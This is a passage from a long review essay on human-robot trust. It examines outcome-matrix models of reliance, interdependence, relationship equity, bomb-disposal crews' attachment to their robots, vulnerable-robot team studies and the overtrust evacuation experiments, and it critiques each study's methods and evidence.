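If a failure would lose her 5 points instead of leaving her with 0, the threshold rises to 90%. If rubble blocks her way, so that working alone is worth only 1, the threshold falls to 20%. She should then send the robot even if she expects it to fail more often than not. An observer who saw her using it constantly could easily think she trusted it, when she was using it because she needed it.

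Poor calibration does damage when her estimate of the robot's success rate and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose she believes the robot succeeds 99% of the time and the true rate is 85%. She overtrusts it, but she would make the same choice if she knew the true rate. If she believes the rate is 90% and it is actually 70%, she relies on the robot when she shouldn't and loses half a point on average.

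The matrix covers only one decision and takes her estimate of *p* as given. Razin and Feigh (2021) observe in *Committing to interdependence* that game theorists have concentrated on single decisions like this one, while human-robot interaction researchers have studied the dimensions and causes of trust. The two fields had worked mostly separately for more than three decades.

### When the robot's action makes no difference

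Suppose she has a colleague ready to search the robot's corridor at once if the robot fails, so that relying on the robot is worth 5 either way. If *p* is the probability that the robot succeeds, her average payoff is 5*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is 5 for any *p*. She would send the robot whether she thought it 99% or 1% reliable, so her trust in it doesn't affect the decision.

Trust can also be irrelevant to her choice even when the robot affects her. Suppose the robot runs a fan that clears smoke from the whole building, and a working fan is worth 2 extra points to her whether she searches one corridor or both. She has good reason to hope the fan works, but it adds the same amount to both options, so it cannot change which one is better. In the matrix, the robot has control over her payoff, but there is no joint control.

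Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, turned this kind of reasoning into a test that a robot could run. A situation demands trust if it meets four conditions:

- The partner does not act before the person has chosen.
- If she relies on the partner, her payoff depends on what the partner does.
- If she does not rely on the partner, her payoff does not depend on it.
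- She prefers having her trust fulfilled to not trusting, and not trusting to having her trust broken.

The corridor search meets the conditions because 5 and 0 differ, 4 and 4 are equal, and 5 is greater than 4, which is greater than 0. Wagner and Arkin add that a person actually trusts her partner only if she also believes it is likely enough to do its part.

Wagner and Arkin ran the test on five standard situations from social psychology. In one, relying on the partner was worth 13 or 6, depending on what the partner did, and not relying was worth 6 either way. Under the test, this situation did not require trust, because the person had nothing to lose by relying on the partner. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma did not require trust either. They call it a case of forced trust, because the partner could hurt the person whatever she did.

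The researchers arbitrarily chose the test's cut-off values for how much a payoff must vary before it counts as dependent. They acknowledge that slightly different payoffs and cut-offs would reverse the result for the prisoner's dilemma. They also wanted experiments to check whether people would classify situations the same way. They built the test so that a robot could recognise when it is relying on a person or a person is relying on it. They have also used outcome matrices to analyse deception.

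A full outcome matrix has a second payoff in each cell for the partner, which is straightforward when both partners are people. A robot has no interests to put at risk, so its designers assign its payoffs, and the idea that each partner holds power over the other applies to it only loosely. But a robot does have limits that a human partner can make up for.

### Required and optional interdependence

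In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) thought Thibaut and Kelley's description of interdependence was too narrow for designers, because it covers only how one partner's behaviour affects the other's outcomes. They define interdependence as all the complementary relationships that partners use to manage dependencies in a joint activity.

Some of these dependencies are required because a partner lacks the knowledge, skill or resources to do something competently alone, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds has to move a heavier load. Others are optional, meaning each partner could manage alone but they do better by helping each other, for example by warning a partner to watch their step or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect from their own observations that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage such optional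 help.

Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog no longer lacks a way to navigate, but now has to control where the dog goes. A robot that takes over part of a job likewise leaves its partner with new work, such as checking on it and correcting it. Johnson and colleagues therefore want robots to have three properties:

- Observability: the partner can see the relevant parts of the robot's status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
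- Predictability: the partner can anticipate the robot's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: the partner can influence what the robot does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The robot should also be able to observe, predict and direct the person. One example is a robot by Terrence Fong that could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through them. When it couldn't tell, it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The operator could observe the obstacle in the picture, direct the robot by answering, and count on being asked. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

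In the corridor example, such features might let the rescuer see that the robot has got stuck, call it back and search its corridor herself, for a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Because she would lose less when the robot fails, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%, and she can sensibly rely on a robot she trusts much less.

Johnson and colleagues tried their approach in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross rough ground, attach a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a vehicle. DARPA rewarded teams for sending less data, to encourage them to build more autonomous robots. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for sending more so that the operator could stay involved, and won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

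Their attempt to automate the hose task shows why they wanted the operator involved. They recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay, but the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to. After many failures, they let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance. Any error still meant starting again, so in the final version the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

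The win fits their argument, but each entry came from a different group of engineers, so it is impossible to tell from the contest how much the design method helped and how much was due to skill at, say, programming the robot to walk. A contest score is also not evidence about trust.

### Does working together make trust more accurate?

Johnson and Bradshaw extended the argument to trust in "The Role of Interdependence in Trust" (2021). They claimed that depending on a machine helps people judge how trustworthy it is, if the machine is observable, predictable and directable. People can then keep exploring how far to trust it as they work.

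Working side by side with a robot may help a person judge how well it performs. A rescuer who carries a stretcher with a robot can feel it lurch, while one who sends it down another corridor has only its report to go on. But shared work reveals only some of a robot's abilities, and a person who cannot manage without the robot may have little chance to compare its work with her own.

In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with 80 participants. Each had ten minutes to rescue eight injured victims in a simple two-dimensional computer world, with an on-screen agent called RescueBot as a partner. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four kinds of team:

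- Complete independence: the participant and the agent could each clear obstacles and rescue victims alone.
- Complementary independence: only the agent could clear obstacles, and only the participant could rescue victims.
- Optional interdependence: each could do everything alone, but joint action was four times faster.
- Required interdependence: they had to do everything jointly.

Extreme rain fell three times during the game. Participants who stayed outside lost 10 points and could not move until the rain stopped. Rescuing everyone earned 36 points. The agent gave advice before each downpour. The first time, it correctly told participants to take shelter. The second time, it wrongly forecast light rain and told them to keep working, and afterwards it explained the error and apologised. The third time, it correctly advised shelter again. After each downpour, participants rated the agent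 on eight items, from 1 to 5.

| Type of team | Trust after correct advice | Trust after wrong advice | Trust after correct advice again | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | .42 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | .40 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | .60 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | .69 |

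Verhagen and colleagues conclude that trust returned to its starting level only in teams without joint action. Trust was significantly lower at the end than at the start in the two groups with joint action, but not significantly different in the two groups without it.

The teams with joint action were more forgiving than that suggests. All four groups ended within 0.2 points of each other, with the required group highest, and their trust never differed significantly. Trust in the joint-action groups started a little higher and fell much further after the wrong advice. The required group then regained 64% of what it had lost, close to the 67% in the complete independence group. Only the optional group, at 38%, was clearly slow to recover. The shortfalls of 0.22 and 0.23 in the groups without joint action could also be real drops that the experiment, with 20 people in each group, was too small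 to confirm.

A well-calibrated person would not have fully regained trust in the agent, because by the end it had been right only two times out of three. The correlations in the last column measure how closely people's ratings followed the agent's accuracy up to that point, which was 100%, then 50%, then 67%. All four are statistically significant, and the higher values in the joint-action groups support Johnson and Bradshaw.

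The support is fairly weak, though. Accuracy took the same three values for everyone, so the correlation is high when people's ratings drop sharply and partly recover, and low when the ratings barely move. The correlation is largely another way of describing the bigger fall in the joint-action groups. It also can't show whether people trusted the agent the right amount, because ratings and accuracy aren't measured in the same units.

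Verhagen and colleagues also report no test of whether the four correlations differ from each other. The 60 ratings in each group came from 20 people who gave three ratings each, which makes comparisons between the correlations less certain than if 60 different people had given one each. Even with 60 people, the gap between .42 and .60 would not be statistically significant, though the gap between .42 and .69 would be.

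### Why reliance did not follow trust

The type of team affected reported trust, but it did not significantly affect how often people followed the agent's advice, or how often they followed it when they should have. Based on the published rates, 58 of the 80 participants followed the first piece of advice, 60 followed the wrong one and 68 followed the last. People therefore relied on the agent most after its mistake, although their reported trust had not fully recovered.

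This may be because the final recommendation was to take shelter, which anyone who had just lost 10 points in the rain had reason to do whether or not they trusted the agent. A better test would have had the agent correctly advise people to stay outside, since following that advice would have meant taking a risk based on what the agent said.

The experimenters varied how much participants needed the agent to clear obstacles and rescue victims, but the agent's mistake was about the weather. Everyone stood to lose the same 10 points by following a bad forecast, so the outcome matrix for that decision was essentially the same in all four groups. On that reasoning, there was little reason to expect the groups to differ in how much they relied on the agent. If the agent had dropped its end of a jointly carried victim, the consequences would have depended directly on the type of team.

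Verhagen and colleagues offer another explanation for the trust ratings. They believe that joint action makes relying on the agent feel riskier and so requires more trust, and they speculate that those teams then learned more about the agent by following the wrong advice. In the required group, 18 of 20 people followed the wrong advice, compared with 12 of 20 in the complete independence group. This fits their explanation, but the overall test found no reliable difference between groups. Their ranking of the risks is also questionable. They consider acting jointly riskier than relying on a partner for something one cannot do oneself, but a participant who cannot move a boulder has no alternative if the agent fails to move it.

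Three ratings are also too few to show how trust develops. The wrong advice always came second and the apology always followed it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the apology from the effect of the next correct forecast. After five more correct forecasts, trust in the joint-action groups might have returned to its starting level or stayed where it was.

The researchers also drew their participants from a narrow group, recruiting them through personal contacts at the university, and 69 of the 80 were between 18 and 24. About half had considerable or extensive experience of computer games and may have treated lost points as an ordinary part of play. Joint action in the study meant pressing buttons next to an icon, whereas people lifting a load with a machine have to match its speed and strength and can get hurt if it lets go.

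### Experiments with physical robots

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on dependence but don't isolate its effect. *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) had people move an object together with a robot and rate its strength on a five-point scale before and after. Their confidence rose more than it had among pairs of people in an earlier study (from 4.63 to 4.89), and ended close to the human level. Johnson and Bradshaw would expect joint work to produce this kind of correction. But people might have learned as much by watching the robot lift something, and no comparison group only watched. Strength is also a small part of what a partner needs to trust, and more than 60% of participants found the robot slower than they would have liked.

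People can share a task with a robot without feeling that they are working with it. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and attentiveness among 80 participants. Attentive robots seemed much warmer than inattentive ones (6.8 against 3.4). Only 15% of people whose robot was neither competent nor attentive described a strong sense of collaboration.

*Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* comes closest to testing dependence. Its sessions took place in late 2025 with a small social robot called Misty-II. Participants first had five minutes to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. They had to rely on the robot because only it had the answers. They then had ten minutes to work out a missing robot's location from technical logs, and could ask Misty for help or ignore it. The tasks match required and optional interdependence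 well, but participants rated their trust only once, after both tasks.

The experimenters mainly compared two ways for the robot to talk. When spoken communication worked reasonably well, participants trusted a robot that offered encouragement and help unprompted more than one that only answered questions. Their accuracy on the tasks did not reliably differ between the two robots. This was a pilot study, and because of dropouts and scheduling, people were not assigned to the robots fully at random.

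To find out how dependence affected trust, the experimenters would have to ask about trust after each task, reverse the task order for half of the participants, and give Misty equally good information in both tasks. Misty knew the right answers in the first task but could not read the logs in the second, so a drop in trust between tasks could have happened because its help was less useful rather than because participants needed it less.

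They would also need to know how much people used the robot when they had the choice. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) proposes a way to count this in on-screen teams that play a cooking game. One partner's action counts as help if it enables a later action by the other, as when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The exchange is constructive only if it contributes to the goal and the partners are not passing the onion back and forth. A similar count for Misty would distinguish participants who solved the logs with its advice from those who worked alone while it stood beside them.

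## Do people come to treat robots as real teammates?

Participants in the Misty experiment worked with the robot for about fifteen minutes. A rescuer who takes the same robot into damaged buildings for a year builds up a history with it, such as jobs that went well, a day when it got stuck and she had to crawl in after it, and perhaps a nickname. That history may change how she reacts the next time it fails and whether she sees it as equipment or as one of the crew.

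### Relationship equity

De Visser and colleagues built their model of human-robot teams around such histories. They describe relationship equity, the running balance of good and bad acts, as a bank that both partners pay into and draw on. In the model, working together is a repeating cycle:

1. Each partner predicts how trustworthy the other is.
2. Each weighs the risk and takes a stance towards the other, which may be open (ready to follow advice, for example) or closed.
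3. They settle how to work together, through explicit rules, unspoken habits or a mix of the two.
4. They do the work and observe each other.
5. Each act adds to the balance or draws on it.
6. The new balance affects how they interpret the next act.

The rescuer may blame a late gas report on bad luck if the robot has a large positive balance. If the balance is negative, the same delay may convince her that the robot is useless.

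A partner can also try to change the balance deliberately. To do this, a robot needs to estimate what the person thinks of it and predict its own failures. If it predicts a failure, it can warn the person, which is a form of trust dampening. If it then succeeds, the warning has lowered the person's trust needlessly. If it fails without warning, it has to apologise or explain afterwards. De Visser and colleagues suspect that unannounced failures are the most common case in teams.

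The idea of a balance comes from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. Gottman and his colleagues plotted a running total for a couple's conversation, which rose with each positive expression and fell with each negative one. Couples who kept up a surplus of positive behaviour did better in both the short and long term.

De Visser and colleagues cite several studies that extend this finding to teams, but one of them is poor support. Fredrickson and Losada claimed in 2005 to have mathematically derived a critical ratio of positive to negative emotion. Brown, Sokal and Friedman showed in 2013 that the derivation was invalid, and the journal published a correction withdrawing it. Positive exchanges may still help teams, as the other studies suggest. The comparison with couples also fits robots only loosely, since robots cannot feel hurt or grateful.

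De Visser and colleagues also describe equity in two ways that can give different answers. One is accumulated benefits minus accumulated costs. The other, which they recommend for measurement, is the area under Gottman's graph. Suppose a robot performs four good acts and two bad ones, each worth one point. Adding together the running balances after each act gives a simple version of the area.

| Order of acts | Balance after each act | Final balance | Area |
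|---|---|---|---|
| Four good, then two bad | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Two bad, then four good | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | −1 |

The final balance is the same, but the area is much larger when the good acts come first, because an early act counts towards every later total. By this measure, a robot that fails in its first week needs many later successes to make up for it. The totals in the Beta model don't depend on order, so an experiment that varied only the order of a robot's successes and failures could help decide between the two models.

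Their central prediction, that trust falls less after a failure when the robot has a good history, is harder to test because the Beta model predicts much the same thing without any goodwill, as the example of the veteran rescuer showed. An experimenter could test whether goodwill also matters by giving two groups robots with identical records of success, one considerate and the other curt, and then having both robots fail.

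### Formal rules and informal habits

De Visser and colleagues also predict that partners will rely more on formal work agreements when equity is low. Such an agreement specifies who owes what to whom, and under what condition. For example, the robot might have to stop and ask the rescuer for permission whenever its gas reading is uncertain. As equity grows, de Visser and colleagues expect partners to need fewer rules and corrections and to cooperate more informally, with jokes, small talk and unspoken habits.

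The prediction is plausible, but teams also adopt more rules when their work is dangerous. A bomb-disposal crew may be very fond of its robot and still follow a strict procedure every time, because one shortcut could kill someone. Researchers who compared that crew with an office team would probably find more rules in the crew, whatever its members felt about the robot. A fair test would compare teams that face the same danger.

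De Visser and colleagues included these two predictions among ten propositions for others to test, and reported no experiment of their own. They said the model was not yet ready to run on a computer, and they deliberately left open how to measure trust. Their first proposition, that a robot should keep track of equity, is a design recommendation. Several others concern apologies, warnings and explanations. Experiments can show whether these techniques work, but not whether equity explains why. The two predictions about work agreements remain proposals, because the main studies of attachment and of robots that express vulnerability did not measure equity or count agreements.

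De Visser and colleagues describe a robot arm, built by Chen and colleagues (2018), that estimates how much its human partner trusts it and moves a critical object only once that trust is high enough. This is similar to keeping a balance of goodwill, but the arm tracks performance trust, the partner's confidence that it can handle objects carefully, and not goodwill.

### Bomb-disposal crews and their robots

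Some of the most detailed evidence about bonds with working robots comes from soldiers. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the remote-controlled robots they used every day. All of them defined a robot as a tool, a machine or a mechanical system, but many also gave their robots names, called them "he" or "she", or spoke of them as pets or mascots.

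One Army sergeant called his robot Elly and coaxed her aloud while she worked on explosives. Another crew slept in their truck for most of the week, with the robot in the centre aisle, and named it Danielle so that the youngest member would have a woman to cuddle with. After a bomb destroyed one man's robot, someone put up a sign at the base with his name on it, written as if the robot were asking why he had killed it. The interviewees often treated such behaviour as a joke, and they also linked it to loneliness, the age of the crew and how long they had worked with a particular robot.

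The same group complained constantly that the robots were unreliable. Robots lost radio contact, ran out of battery or spun in circles for no apparent reason. An Air Force sergeant said he had never had much confidence in his robot. An Army sergeant said that if his team felt anything towards their robot, it was anger and frustration. Carpenter calls this mixture of affection, dependence and irritation the Robot Accommodation Dilemma.

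Fondness, trust and reliance are therefore separate. An operator could be fond of the robot, doubt that it would work, and still send it every day. The crews sent robots whenever they could because otherwise someone had to put on a protective suit and walk up to the bomb. In terms of the outcome matrix, working alone was so dangerous that even a robot with a poor record was worth using.

Operators who felt affection for a robot did not always see it as a separate being. Some described the robot as an extension of their own hands, and some said they could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved. One senior Navy operator's ideal robot was a remote-controlled double of himself. A person may be attached to such a machine much as a musician is to an instrument, without regarding it as a colleague.

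Carpenter reports that danger to the robot did not affect operators' decisions. This is based on operators' own accounts, and some of them were comparing the loss of a robot with a person's death. Even someone very fond of a robot would be expected to save the person. A less extreme choice, such as whether to spend another ten minutes in a dangerous street to save the robot, would better show how fondness affects decisions. When Carpenter asked the sergeant who had named his robot Elly whether he had ever hesitated to risk it, he said yes and no. He would always risk a robot before a person, but after four months with one he knew its quirks and didn't want to learn a new one.

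Only 23 people took part, and Carpenter cautions against generalising to all bomb-disposal personnel. Participants were also recalling events, sometimes long afterwards, and may have played down feelings that would embarrass them among soldiers.

### Does attachment improve a team's work?

*Emotional Attachment, Performance, and Viability in Teams Collaborating with Embodied Physical Action* (You and Robert, 2018) examines whether attachment helps a team by measuring performance as well as feelings. The study involved 114 people in 57 teams. Each team had two people and two small LEGO robots, and had to deliver five water bottles. The first person drove a robot around obstacles to a handover point. The second person used the other robot to carry the bottles to the finish. The three fastest teams won cash prizes.

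You and Robert tried two ways of strengthening people's attachment to robots. In 28 teams, each person built the head of their own robot, which took about eight and a half minutes on average. In 28 teams, half of which had also built robot heads, people chose a team name, put on basketball jerseys and dressed the robots in infant clothes. Afterwards, everyone rated statements such as "This robot is dear to me" from 1 to 5. Both activities raised attachment (standardised effects of .31 for building and .43 for the name and uniforms), but the average rating was only 2.82.

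Teams that were more attached to their robots finished faster (a standardised effect of −.34 on time). The average team took 259 seconds, and a team with attachment one standard deviation higher (0.79 points on the scale) was expected to take about 17 seconds less. More attached teams were also more willing to keep working together (.47).

Sangseok You and Lionel Robert's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that attachment leads to better performance. They assigned teams at random to build robots or wear uniforms, but could not assign attachment itself. The teams also saw their times before they answered the questionnaire, so people who had just done well may have felt warmer towards their robot as a result.

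If attachment makes teams faster, the two activities that strengthened it should also have shortened their times. Building the heads had a correlation of .00 with time. The other coefficients imply that the builders should have been about 10 seconds faster, although 57 teams are too few to rule out a difference that small. The teams with names and uniforms were about 33 seconds faster, roughly twice as much as their extra attachment would explain. The uniforms may have helped mainly by making the two people feel like a team with each other, and less by attaching them to the robots.

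The questionnaires in You and Robert's study did not cover trust in the robots, and robots under full remote control made few decisions to trust them with. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether people who like a robot trust it more. You and Robert also cite earlier research in which people attached to an avatar or a website were more inclined to keep using it, so affection might keep someone using a robot whose performance no longer justifies it.

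Attachment to a robot can also divide a team. *U-M Study*, a DBusiness news report on later research by You and Robert, describes workers who became more attached to a robot than to their colleagues. Some teams split into subgroups that behaved more like competitors. The research consisted of a laboratory experiment and a separate qualitative study.

### How a vulnerable robot changes a conversation

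A robot can also change how the people on a team treat each other. Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* with 105 people in 35 teams. In each team, three people and a small humanoid robot called Echo played a tablet game in which each player built one section of a railway. If one player failed, the whole team failed the round.

The researchers tried to make it embarrassing to admit a mistake by telling the players that children found the game easy and pointing to a fake list of high scores that no team could reach. The program also secretly made every player, including the robot, fail twice in 30 rounds. After each round, the robot in the control teams made a neutral comment, such as how much time was left. In the other teams, it made what the researchers called a vulnerable statement. It might admit a mistake and say it felt bad about letting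 everyone down, tell a story about itself, or make a joke.

People whose robot made vulnerable statements looked at it and responded to it more. In tense moments they were also more likely to explain their own mistakes, console a teammate who had failed, and laugh together. Sebo and colleagues call this a ripple effect because the robot's behaviour seemed to spread to how people treated each other.

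*Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020) used the same game to study conversation in more detail. It analysed 153 people in 51 groups and added a condition in which the robot said nothing at the end of each round. The last two columns of the table give the total talk across all groups in each condition.

| Robot's comments after each round | Average talk per person | Total talk to other people | Total talk to the robot |
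|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 254 seconds | 178 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Neutral | 124 seconds | 83 minutes | 10 minutes |
| None | 120 seconds | 83 minutes | 6 minutes |

People with the vulnerable robot talked about twice as much as people with the neutral robot (p = .001) or the silent one (p = .004). They directed about 12% of their talk to the robot, and people with the neutral robot directed 11%, so most of the extra talk was between people. Over the rounds, people with the vulnerable robot also responded increasingly to what their human teammates said, more so than people with the neutral robot.

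Groups whose robot stayed silent after the rounds shared the talking time least evenly, but vulnerable comments did not make the conversation more equal than neutral comments did. People with a vulnerable robot described their groups as more positive and more fun than people in the other two conditions did, but they were no more likely to call their groups supportive.

Traeger and colleagues attribute the extra talk to the vulnerability of the robot's speech. But the "vulnerable" robot was also more entertaining than one that counted pieces of track, because it told jokes and talked about its soccer team's undefeated season. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need a third talking robot that joked and told stories but never admitted a weakness. The robot had no soccer team, so its stories also raise the question of deception.

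The two studies shared a game, a type of robot and several researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In the 2018 experiment, the program set the failures in advance, so more talking could not improve the score. Most players somewhat suspected the game was rigged, but they still discussed strategy and tried to work out who had failed. Both studies offer better evidence about relations between people than about trust in the robot, because nobody had to decide whether to rely on Echo for anything important.

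De Visser and colleagues also predict that behaviour which spreads through a team will help it when equity is high and harm it when equity is low. In the ripple effect that Sebo and colleagues found, helpful behaviour spread between people who mostly did not know each other. They did not compare teams with good and bad histories, so the part of the prediction that depends on equity is still untested.

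### What a teammate needs

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass doubted that robots could be teammates. In "Can Robots Be Teammates?" (2007), they compared robots with the requirements for a good team member identified in research on human teams. Robots lack humanlike mental models, the internal pictures of the task and of each other that teammates use to anticipate what will happen. They also lack a sense of self, so they have no interests of their own to sacrifice for the team. Groom and Nass argued that people might therefore distrust robots and reject them from their teams, and they suggested organising groups of people and robots in other ways.

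Carpenter's interviews count against the prediction that people will reject robots. Her interviewees distrusted their robots in many ways, but they kept them, repaired them and relied on them in mortal danger. However, the interviews mostly support Groom and Nass's view that robots are not real teammates. The interviewees described their human colleagues in terms of family, brotherhood and trust, and rarely described their work with robots that way. One man said that robots almost became like a team member, then added that losing one was nowhere near as bad as seeing a friend wounded. Another said robots were used because they were "expendable".

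The experiments by Sebo, Traeger and their colleagues show that a robot can do some of a teammate's work without a sense of self. Echo could not feel bad about losing a round, but people consoled one another more when it said it did. Design may also provide some of the practical benefits of shared mental models. If a robot shows what it is doing and behaves predictably, as Johnson and colleagues recommended, its operator can plan around it even if the robot has no picture of itself.

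Engineering can do less about obligation. A human teammate who causes an accident can feel responsible, accept blame and try to make amends. A robot can say it is sorry, but it has nothing to lose if its partners stop trusting it. Carpenter describes the relationship as one-way because the robots in her study could not return purposeful social signals. Newer robots can hold a conversation, which addresses her objection more fully than Groom and Nass's objection that robots lack a sense of self.

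Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "teammate". A bomb-disposal robot qualifies if teammates need only a shared goal and actions that depend on each other, but not if they must also owe each other loyalty. Most of Carpenter's interviewees seem to have used the word in the stricter sense.

### Relationships that last months

Equity is supposed to build up over months or years, but the experiments are far too short to show this. Participants in You and Robert's experiment spent 25 to 30 minutes in the room with their robots, and the railway game lasted about as long. De Visser and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, with few exceptions, researchers had little understanding of how trust forms and changes over time. Work from late 2025, such as the experiment with Misty, still relied on single sessions. Carpenter's interviewees had the necessary experience, but she recorded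 their memories of it rather than their trust as it developed.

Studies that follow people and robots at work for weeks or months are rare. Two of the better-known ones date from 2012, one on a robot in a hospital and one on a robot that delivered snacks in an office. The researchers You and Robert cite both as evidence that employees form strong bonds with robots in their work group. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues ran the snack service for four months. Employees named the robot and dressed it. Some became protective of it, and some were jealous of how it treated other people.

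Four months gives the novelty some time to wear off, so these reactions are better evidence of a lasting bond than a questionnaire after half an hour. They are still weak evidence of trust, because if the robot failed, someone just went without a snack. The employees never had to decide whether to rely on it for anything that could hurt them.

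## Do people trust robots more or less than they should, and what corrects it?

In a mock fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, by contrast, people seemed to trust a robot with their lives, even though some had just watched it get lost. The experiment is among the best-known evidence that people trust robots too much.

### The mock fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a staged emergency after seeing it do an ordinary job. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's purpose. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and driven by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. While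 the volunteer completed a survey and read a magazine article there with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm.

When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

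The main comparison involved 26 people. According to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the experimenters, the robot had gone straight to the conference room for 13 of them. For the other 13, it had taken a roundabout route that included entering the wrong room and circling twice. All 26 followed it in the emergency.

The researchers then tested 16 more people with robots that performed worse. In some cases the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter said it had broken down. In others it made obvious errors during the emergency, such as pointing to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All of the first 26 had followed it, so 11 of these 16 must have too.

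All 13 people followed the robot after it had got lost, which shows that people commonly follow a robot after a bad performance. But the group was too small to rule out that a bad performance would deter one person in five. If only 80% of people would follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would still all follow it about one time in 18.

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake either. The familiar way out led through the smoke-filled hallway, so the volunteers had a reason to try another exit whatever they thought of the robot. The blocked room is a better example of overtrust, because people could see that the robot was sending them towards furniture, and some still went.

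According to Wagner, participants said afterwards that they had trusted the robot. They had concentrated on it, and few had noticed the exit sign. Those who never saw the sign were following the only guidance they noticed, not choosing the robot over the sign. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility for the decision to the robot. These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is inattention, making the exit sign brighter might help more than making the robot express less confidence.

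### Trusting the robot or obeying the experiment?

The volunteers may have been cooperating with the researchers more than trusting the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered whether participants knew they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, which supports the first explanation. They had also followed this robot at the start of the session at the researchers' request, so they may have taken its pointing arms as the next instruction.

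Simulations give some idea of how much the setting matters. According to the Georgia Tech announcement, people in earlier simulations had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual experiment with less stark results. A robot guided remote participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then offered to help them escape an emergency. In one version it led them all the way to the exit, and in the other a series of robots pointed the way. The table shows how many followed.

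| What participants had seen | Robot led them all the way | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, its earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, but 60% still did. This is the closest comparison with the mock fire, where 13 out of 13 people followed the robot. Physical presence is one possible reason for the large gap, but the two experiments also differed in their participants, their buildings and how the robot gave directions. Wagner reports "mixed results" from his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical robots.

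Better evidence against mere obedience comes from people who didn't know they were in an experiment, and so couldn't have been trying to please a researcher. In "Piggybacking Robots" (2017), Booth and colleagues had a robot ask passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, but 16 of 21 did when it posed as a food delivery robot. Wagner adds that the students had recently received warnings about security. In interviews afterwards, 15 said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway. But the study also counts against a general readiness to obey robots, since most people refused the robot when it had no plausible reason to be there.

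The closest thing to a replication of the mock fire is *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes Wagner. They set off a smoke alarm without warning and had a robot offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. They tested 112 people and report that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 but no whole number out of 112, so they apparently left a few people out. The study compared individuals with groups and two ways of guiding people, so it supports the high rate of following but doesn't show that people ignore a robot's earlier mistakes.

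In 2021, Wagner knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own group. About 12% of evacuees followed that robot. Because 12% and 95% are so far apart, neither rate can be treated as typical. A stronger test would be to set off the alarm after participants had been paid and thought the study was over. Some could see a cardboard arrow instead of a robot. If they followed the arrow just as readily, the original result would be weak evidence of trust in robots.

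### Odd requests and private questions

Robots can also get people to do strange things outside emergencies. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, introduced people to a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests, such as to pour orange juice into a potted plant. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to have much influence on whether they complied. Compliance did depend on the request, for example on whether its effects could be undone.

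That last finding fits the outcome matrix, in which a person needs more trust to rely on the robot when the possible loss is greater. But obedience would explain it equally well, because a polite participant may go along with silly requests and refuse only those that would cause permanent damage. Compliance with harmless requests is therefore weak evidence of trust.

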